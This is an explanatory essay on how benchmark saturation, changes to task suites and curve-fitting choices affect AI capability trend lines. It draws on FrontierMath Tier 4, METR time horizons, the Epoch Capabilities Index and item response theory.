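# Do AI capability trend lines hold when their test suites saturate?

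## What a capability trend line is, and why it depends on its tests

A capability trend line is a line drawn through the test results of successive AI models, on a chart that plots some measure of ability against release date. Researchers use these lines to estimate how fast AI systems are improving and whether the pace is changing. The estimates also matter outside research because many leading developers have committed to basing their safety measures on what their models can do, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

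Each point on such a chart comes from a test. A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks that testers give to one model after another. A benchmark is a published test with its own tasks and its own score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Testers run the model inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts and tools and sets limits on time or text. The tasks, the harness, the scoring rules and the statistics that turn raw results into a number together make up the instrument. A score is a reading of one model on one instrument, though people often talk about it as if it belonged to the model alone.

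Most trend lines follow the frontier, meaning the models that set a new best score when they came out. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. When a measure grows exponentially, researchers usually quote the slope as a doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, a reading of 1 hour becomes 4 hours after a year and 16 hours after two years. When a measure grows linearly, the slope is in points per year.

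A single benchmark makes a poor long-run trend line because its score separates models only in the middle of its range, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Two bad models can both score 0%, and two very good ones 100%, even if one is better than the other. Models now pass through the middle quickly. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that the score no longer separates them. The trend line is then flat, however fast the models improve.

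### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch released it in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). At the time, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Models that reason at length before answering soon made progress on its three tiers of difficulty, so Epoch added a fourth on 11 July 2025. Tier 4 had 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and then reducing it to a question with a checkable answer. On its page of sample problems, Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

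量子位 reports a best score of about 5% at launch. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 private problems that Epoch used for scoring. Later OpenAI models scored steadily higher. Epoch AI reported 13% (six problems) for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% for its new flagship in *GPT-6 Astra*. By 12 September, Astra had also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

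The first and last scores in that climb come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems, two of them public, and Astra's 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the other 41. If none of the 19 faulty problems could be answered correctly as first written, a perfect solver would have scored 31 out of the original 50, or 62%. So GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may have been closer to the old maximum than it looked, and the corrections may explain part of the jump from there to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on the new set. They can't explain most of the fourteen-month rise, though, because at least 28 of the 40 problems Astra solved were unchanged from the old set, and o4-mini had solved only three problems in all.

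The harness also changed. Epoch allows each model a budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In November 2025 it raised that budget tenfold because models kept hitting the limit, and it re-ran only a selection of recent strong models, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch's staff ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because their usual connection to the model kept timing out. OpenAI produced the 97.6% itself and reports the best result at any effort setting. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't suggest that it benefited from leaked problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 scored problems, with solutions, but the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems that Epoch had held back.

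The test has 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Astra is only one problem short of a perfect score. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5, a model from its rival Anthropic, at 87.8%, while 量子位 lists it at 90.2%, a difference of one problem. A discrepancy of this size hardly matters while scores are climbing from 13% to 31%, but here it is as large as the biggest improvement a model could make over Astra.

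Astra scored only 3% on a harder test from the same autumn. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked AI systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems from a catalogue of Erdős problems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems and four other systems solved none, so the test can't rank those four against each other. Nobody can continue the Tier 4 line from 97.6% to 3% without first working out how much harder the new problems are.

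### Two measures built to last longer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning, which take skilled people from a second to about 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and ran each model about eight times per task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a curve fitted to its results gives it an even chance of success. It does not measure how long the model can keep working. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of frontier models doubled about every 207 days. An ordinary percentage score could hardly have covered both models, because GPT-2 would score zero on any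 test hard enough for o3. Testers can also add longer tasks later and keep measuring in hours, though they still need tasks that the best models fail.

A composite index combines many ordinary benchmarks into one number. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, assuming that a single figure can describe each model's capability, much as an Elo rating describes a chess player's strength. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still separate the models. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. ECI values are meaningful only in comparisons between models. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even when its own data have not changed.

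### Linking an old test to a new one

A score on last year's test and a score on this year's are numbers on two different scales. To compare them, testers need something that appears on both sides, and that can be a set of tasks or a set of models. Here is an invented case with shared tasks:

- The old test and the new test have 20 tasks each, and ten tasks appear in both.
- Last year's model took the old test and solved 8 of 20: five shared tasks and three others.
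- This year's model took the new test and solved 9 of 20: eight shared tasks and one other.
- Going by the totals, 8 and 9, almost nothing happened.
- On the ten shared tasks the score rose from five to eight, so the models did improve, and the new test is harder.

With shared test-takers, the tests need have no task in common, but some model has to take both:

- Model A took only the old test and scored 40%.
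- Model B took both tests and scored 70% on the old one and 20% on the new one.
- Model C took only the new test and scored 50%.
- Model B is the same model each time, so its fall from 70% to 20% shows how much harder the new test is.
- B beat A and C beat B, so C ranks well above A, although 40% and 50% look close.

The corrected Tier 4 kept 31 problems unchanged, and these could link its results to those from the earlier version. Anyone with the problem-by-problem results could compare GPT-5.4 Pro with Astra on those problems alone, as long as the harness was the same. The ECI instead links benchmarks through the models they share, and Epoch AI uses those models' results to infer how hard each benchmark is. Epoch's re-runs after the tenfold increase in the token budget also rely on shared models, but they link results from two versions of the harness.

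Both kinds of link can fail. If the shared tasks leak into training data, new models improve on those tasks and perhaps on nothing else. A link through test-takers works only while the old model is available, and companies retire models. Kwa and colleagues could no longer run the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest substitutes, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted the results at the original models' release dates.

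Saturation weakens the links between tests as well as the scores themselves. A model that links two tests should score somewhere in the middle of both. Astra links Tier 4 and the Erdős problems poorly because it missed only one Tier 4 problem and solved only two Erdős problems. Any estimate of the difference in difficulty between the two tests would rest on those three problems.

### Models or instrument

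When a trend line jumps, bends or goes flat, the models may have changed, the tests may have changed, or both. An invented example shows how easy these are to confuse. Suppose time horizons double every six months, so four models released six months apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. After the second model, the testers switch to a new suite that gives readings 50% higher, and they don't re-run the old models. The chart now shows 1, 2, 6 and 12 hours. A straight line fitted to those points, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, gives a doubling time of a little under five months, even though the models improved at a constant pace. If the testers re-run the first two models on the new suite, the readings become 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours, and the line gives the correct doubling time of six months.

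Adamczewski and Bloom deal with this by giving every model the same problems, harness and budget. This works until models saturate the test, and then someone has to change the setup. Whether a claim about the speed of AI progress would still hold under another reasonable setup depends on the kind of claim. People draw four kinds from these charts: claims about a model's level, the order of models, the rate of progress, and a change in that rate.

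A claim about level, such as o3's horizon of 110 minutes, depends directly on the choice of tasks. In the invented example, every reading was still 50% above the true horizon after re-running the old models, but the doubling time was correct. Kwa and colleagues rely on the same distinction between level and growth rate when they argue that their long-range conclusion would survive a tenfold error in the absolute measurements. At their doubling time, an error of that size across all models would shift the line by a little under two years without changing its slope.

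Models can keep their order when a test's scale is stretched or squeezed, because a higher score remains a higher score, but the order may change when the test's content does. In OpenAI's own table, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 97.6% to 87.8%, but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic benchmark, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Neither ranking is wrong, so deciding which model is better requires choosing a test or a way of averaging the scores.

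A test suite's errors distort the measured rate of progress only if they differ between old and new models. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in their slope than in any single model's horizon, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all the horizons together. This is a good argument for errors that all models share, but it doesn't cover errors that affect only the newest models, such as those caused by the suite's ceiling.

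A change in a trend's rate is harder to establish than a steady rate. It requires comparing two slopes, each based on fewer models, and a new suite or a larger token budget near the supposed turning point can look like a change in rate. Early evidence of a speedup was limited. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but wrote only that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. Claims about the pace of the ECI always require this harder comparison, because Epoch AI holds that the index's slope has no meaning as an absolute number and that only relative changes in it indicate faster or slower progress.

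## What a task suite can still show once models near its ceiling

How much a suite's ceiling distorts a trend line depends on how much testers learn from each attempt at a task. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, has a formula for that amount.

### The value of one attempt

The two-parameter version of the theory describes each task by two numbers. The difficulty is the level of ability at which a model has an even chance of success, and the slope is how sharply that chance changes around this level. With ability θ, difficulty b and slope a, the chance of success is

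p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate the information in an attempt, meaning how much the attempt narrows the estimate of ability. Each attempt contributes slope² × p(1 − p).

If ability rises by a small amount, the chance of success, p, rises by slope × p(1 − p) times that amount. The outcome of one attempt also varies by luck, with variance p(1 − p). The information from one attempt is the square of slope × p(1 − p) divided by this variance, which simplifies to slope² × p(1 − p). Information from separate attempts adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

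| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one task at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A task that a model solves half the time gives testers as much information about its ability as about 5 tasks it solves 95% of the time, or 25 it solves 99% of the time. The curve relating ability to success rate is flat near the top, so ability can rise a long way with little change in the score. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of ability raises a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%, or from 99% to 99.6%. The curve is equally flat near the bottom, so a task that a model solves 1% of the time gives as little information as one it solves 99% of the time.

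A steeper slope does little to make an easy task more informative. It multiplies the information at any given p, but it also pushes p closer to 100% for a model already well above the task's difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that a steeper slope adds a lot of information when difficulty and ability are close, but only a modest amount when they are far apart.

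Even a benchmark that hasn't saturated has many questions that add little information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and for several of these benchmarks about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score. Their method picks each question to suit the language model's estimated ability. This saves money but doesn't raise the benchmark's ceiling, because the method can only pick from existing questions.

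### Two strong models on 228 tasks

METR's second time-horizon suite has 228 tasks. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of failing each task, another has a 1% chance, and each attempts every task once. On average, the first will fail 4.6 tasks and the second 2.3. This expected gap of 2.3 is smaller than its standard error of 2.6. The worse model will come out ahead in about one comparison in seven, and the two will tie in about one in nine.

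The better of these two models has about twice the odds of success (99 to 1 against 49 to 1), which is a sizable difference in ability. In the middle of the range, doubling the odds raises a model's success rate from 50% to 67%. On 228 tasks, that would be a gap of 38 or 39 successes, nearly four times its standard error. To distinguish the two strong models at the usual 95% confidence level, testers would need about 1,100 tasks of the same kind.

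Evaluators could also repeat the tasks. METR runs each one about eight times, which would give 1,824 attempts, an expected gap of 18 failures and a standard error of about 7. This only works if the failures are scattered across tasks. If a model keeps failing the same few tasks, the extra attempts mostly confirm which tasks those are.

Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, and near the ceiling the hard ones provide most of the remaining information. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks with equal slopes, and an AI model has a 99% chance of solving each of 90 tasks and a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10. Its expected score is about 94%, and the ten hard tasks provide about three-quarters of the information. Esposito and Zhang (2026) generalize this in *The Benchmark Ceiling* with a model in which a question best separates the leading AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability.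 As AI models improve, the useful part of the benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions and then disappears. Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacement questions become increasingly expensive to write. That claim depends on a cost assumption in their model, although METR's shortage of long tasks is consistent with it.

### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

Wrong answer keys, like the faulty problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, keep even a perfect model below 100%, so a benchmark stops being useful at a lower score than it seems to. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and 5 wrong keys, and one model scores 90% and its successor 94%. Apparent failures fall from 10 to 6, a drop of 40%. But the wrong keys account for 5 failures for each model, so real failures fall from 5 to 1, a drop of 80%. Fitting an S-curve that tops out at 100% to these scores gives a gain in ability about a third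 as large as the real one. A trend line drawn through such scores will seem to slow down as models approach the true ceiling, even if progress is steady.

Some versions of item response theory allow a question's maximum success rate to be below 100%. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) give each question two further parameters, the chance of guessing the answer and an upper limit on the chance of success, which they call feasibility. In their formula, the information a question provides about a model's ability falls to zero as the model's chance of success nears that limit. With a slope of 1 and no guessing, a question that a model gets right 94% of the time contributes 0.056 if the limit is 100%. If the limit is 95%, it contributes 0.0017, or about 32 times less.

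It is less clear whether anyone can estimate such limits from scores alone. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added an upper limit to their statistical model, the fit did not improve enough to justify the extra parameter on any of the eight safety benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks test whether an AI model refuses harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or coding. Checking the answer keys by hand looks like the safer way to find the true ceiling.

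### How many benchmarks have saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers, and found signs of saturation in 29.

Their test compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best. They divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error to get R, then calculate an index between 0 and 1, exp(−R²). An index of 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation. In 14 of the 29 cases the index was 0.9 or more.

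Akhtar and colleagues' list is better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are, because their count of 29 depends on a debatable standard error. For a test of n questions, they calculate it as if there were only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%. With √900 = 30 questions, the standard error of the gap is 8.4 percentage points and the index is 0.80, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 900 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is 0.001, so the same scores count as clearly different. There is a case for the cautious version, because leaderboard scores also vary with prompts and settings, which the number of questions doesn't capture. But using all the questions makes every standard error smaller, so the count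 could only stay the same or fall. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92).

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the top models score alike and near the ceiling, from stagnation, where they only score alike, but the index doesn't separate the two. For the Erdős problems, where Astra's two solutions were the only ones, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation even though 66 problems are still open. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again once models improve, but one at its ceiling won't unless someone adds harder questions.

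Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the measure of saturation uses the standard error, which depends on the number of questions. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, though the sample included only four private ones. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaks into training data. These benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also 21 months older on average, so the comparison can't separate the effect of these problems from that of age.

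### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

When two models both solve a task, they get the same score on it. Their transcripts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, tests whether those differences reveal ability that the score no longer shows.

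The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict the ability of each new group from the one before. The procedure had four steps, which they repeated in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

- They took the three strongest models of the earlier half-year and called a task saturated if all three had solved it.
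- They measured every model's real ability on the remaining, harder tasks, using item response theory.
- They gave each prediction method transcripts from the saturated tasks only, and only those in which the model had succeeded.
- They compared the predicted abilities of the new models with the measured ones.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct solutions to the same task and predicted which came from the more capable model. The researchers first tested the judge on pairs of older models of known ability to measure how often it picked the stronger one for a given gap in ability. They then used its predictions for pairs of old and new models to place the new ones on the same scale.

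In one example, gpt-oss-20b and the newer GLM-5.2 both answered a physics question correctly. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer in both orders of presentation because it derived a result that gpt-oss-20b had only recalled. The judge missed a small mathematical error in the derivation, so it may have rewarded appearing thorough as much as actual quality. However, simple measures such as transcript length predicted ability much less well.

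Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In units of ability, the typical error was about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The advantage was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Much of the signal was in the models' reasoning, which companies often hide. Removing the reasoning made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

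### A low bar to clear

That baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. It fairly reflects what we can learn from saturated scores alone, because all the models solved the tasks. But it ignores the common knowledge that new models tend to be better than old ones. A stronger baseline would extend the recent trend by one half-year without using any transcripts. The study doesn't include this comparison in the main text or the appendices.

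The study does list an overall ability estimate for almost every model, so a rough version is easy to compute. For early 2026, take the average for late 2025 and add the rise since early 2025:

| Early 2026 | Study: previous average | Study: pairwise judging | Rough: previous average | Rough: extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
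| Coding | 1.64 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

All figures are mean squared errors. The rough columns use ability estimates from all tasks, whereas the study's own errors cover only the harder tasks, so the fairest comparison is between each method and the baseline next to it. The rough figures for mathematics cover seven of the eight models. Averaged over the four domains, the extended trend reduces error by 64% relative to its baseline, and pairwise judging reduces it by 73% relative to its own. The trend does better in science, pairwise judging does better in coding and cybersecurity, and both do worse than the baseline in mathematics, where progress slowed. This is a crude calculation on a handful of models, but it suggests that a large part of the headline factor of 5.3 comes from a weak baseline.

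A trend line can't rank models released in the same half-year because it gives them all the same value. Even if it matched the group's average exactly, its error would equal the spread of the models around that average. For coding in late 2025, that spread is about 0.62 on the rough figures, while pairwise judging had an error of only 0.17, so the transcripts clearly did separate models of the same generation. In the other seven combinations of domain and half-year behind the headline result, pairwise judging did about as well as a perfectly placed trend line, or worse. Nobody can place a trend line perfectly in advance, so this is a harsh standard, but it leaves coding as the strongest case for the method.

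### Carrying a trend line past the ceiling

How saturated the tasks were also matters for a long-run chart. In the main experiment, a task counted as saturated when three strong older models had solved it, so weaker models could still fail it. The LASR Labs team then tightened the rule until every old and new model in the comparison had to solve the task. The error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's, and in science it was slightly higher than the baseline's.

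The method also needs older reference models whose ability testers have measured on tasks hard enough to separate them. Once the whole benchmark has saturated, the newest models that qualify fall further behind with every release. In science, the error in predicting the models of early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from the half-year before, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Testers could instead use models whose ability they had only predicted as the next reference group, but each round of predictions would then carry over the errors of the one before.

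Back-tests on earlier models gave mixed results. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four out of ten cases. It did worst in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the sample arrived. The judges, which were models from late 2024, rated the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the study's overall estimates, the best mathematics model of early 2025 was only about 1.5 units better than the best of late 2024, so a trend line continued by these judges would probably have shown the frontier as flat or falling when it was rising sharply.

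## How a time horizon is calculated, and what happens at the edge of the suite

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR calculates it from passes and failures on a fixed set of tasks. No task in its second suite, TH1.1, takes a person more than 30 hours. As models approach that limit, their measured time horizons depend less on their results and more on the shape of the curve that METR fits to those results.

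### How long each task takes a person

For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most participants were contractors in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who earned bonuses for finishing a task and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the length would be two hours, the square root of 1 × 4, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions.

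These hours measure how long a task takes a skilled newcomer. On a few real issues from METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Counting only successful attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up. On the longer tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues still counted only successes because many failures seemed to come from the pay scheme, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Their method gave the contractors themselves a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this horizon artificially low.

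### From passes and failures to hours

In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR's web page of current readings, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now gives the number as six. METR checks each attempt for cheating, then scores it as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research tasks with an eight-hour limit, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

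Many tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can solve one crossword can usually solve the others, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. TH1.1 has about 80 families.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

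Here t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of passing it, and log is the natural logarithm. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

over all tasks, where w is a task's weight and S is the share of attempts that the model passed.

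The formula resembles the one from item response theory, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it instead of on the models' results, and fits a slope for each model instead of each task. METR can therefore fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the time horizons of old ones.

The same two numbers give the horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4. Solving for t gives

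80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon therefore depends on results across the whole suite, including tasks the model usually fails. One of the paper's main authors warned in a January 2026 METR note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks it passes about 20% of the time. Better results on hard tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that describes easier tasks.

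To estimate uncertainty, METR repeats the fit on thousands of resampled versions of the data. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. METR publishes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval, so its width mainly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate from the first suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was entirely unclear whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

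The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date. If the logarithm rises by b per day, the doubling time is (log 2)/b days. The long-run estimate is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval is far narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.5, partly because errors that all models share don't affect the slope. The 80% horizons gave almost the same doubling time, 204 days.

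### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis of its own method. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The ratio of the two equals 4^(1/β), so β is about 0.6, and the fitted curve predicts the following success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
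|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 123 hours | 20% |

The suite's longest tasks are about 30 hours long, so no result can confirm or contradict Opus 4.6's curve below 37%. For o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes and a more typical slope of 0.85, the predicted success rate at 30 hours is under 10%. The suite had tasks on both sides of o3's 50% point to constrain its curve, but for Opus 4.6 it had many shorter tasks and few longer ones.

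### Why failing an easy task lengthens the horizon

In METR's formula, a failed attempt lowers the sum more when the curve predicted a higher chance of success. The sum falls by 0.7 if the predicted chance was 50%, and by 6.9 if it was 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore outweigh many results on hard ones.

Strong models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A flatter curve fits these results better because it predicts more such failures, but it also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. If the suite had many 60-hour and 100-hour tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, those failures would pull the curve back down.

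METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes. The model now had a strictly better record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. These two values imply that the fitted curve has a slope of about 0.9 instead of 0.6. The new curve crosses the old one at around five hours, so it predicts more successes on shorter tasks and fewer on longer ones. At 30 hours, it predicts a success rate of about 25% instead of 37%. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon changed by a large amount.

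In the extreme case, a model fails 5% of its attempts at every task length. The best fit is then a flat line at 95% success, which never reaches 50%, so the calculated horizon is infinite. The method depends on failures that become more common as tasks get longer, and a model that has nearly mastered the suite produces few of them.

### The mistake that METR corrected

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised ten times the sum above, minus β². The β² term is a penalty of a kind called regularization, which statisticians often add to keep a model from following noise in its data. Here it made every fitted curve slightly too flat.

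Flattening a curve pivots it around the lengths where most of the informative tasks lie, which moves the model's 50% point further from those lengths. Strong models' 50% points are on the long side of those tasks and weak models' are on the short side, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models, tended to shorten those of weak ones and stretched the trend line between them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR had first published a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6.

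Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the strength of this penalty barely affected the long-run trend. That was reasonable evidence for the models of the time, but it didn't apply to models near the end of the suite.

### Other reasonable choices

METR then tried changes that were matters of judgement, and the table shows how they affected Opus 4.6's time horizon. The horizons marked "about" are calculated from the percentages METR published.

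| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One common slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | less affected |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

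The common slope comes from a set of about ten alternative curves. Some allow for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others follow local averages without assuming an S-shape. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The common slope predicted best, although several other curves, including the standard one, did similarly well. This casts doubt on Opus 4.6's unusually flat slope of 0.6. In the original paper, 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1.0. The common slope is also about 0.8. With so few long tasks, Opus 4.6's flatter slope may be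 mostly noise, and an estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes is at least as credible as 12 hours. The comparison can't settle which estimate is right, because the left-out tasks also stop at 30 hours.

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public and all count as eight hours long. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The tasks reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR therefore treats the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. That seems right, but the drop also means that the 12-hour estimate partly reflects one type of work.

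### Noise in the human times

The published intervals treat each task's length as exact, although METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4.

Such errors don't simply cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include some whose times were overestimated as well as some that really are long. If a model passes a task recorded as ten hours that should have counted as five, its horizon comes out too long. Capping every task length at eight hours is a simple remedy. It lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for all the long horizons.

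METR also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds noise to the data and measures the effect, because the existing noise can't be removed directly. METR made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each copy, and extended the pattern back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the pattern implies that doubling the noise variance would raise the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the existing noise would lower it to 7 hours 38 minutes.

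That figure is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In the simulations, the added noise sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so if the correction is roughly right, it lowers only the newest end of the trend line, by about two-thirds of a doubling for Opus 4.6.

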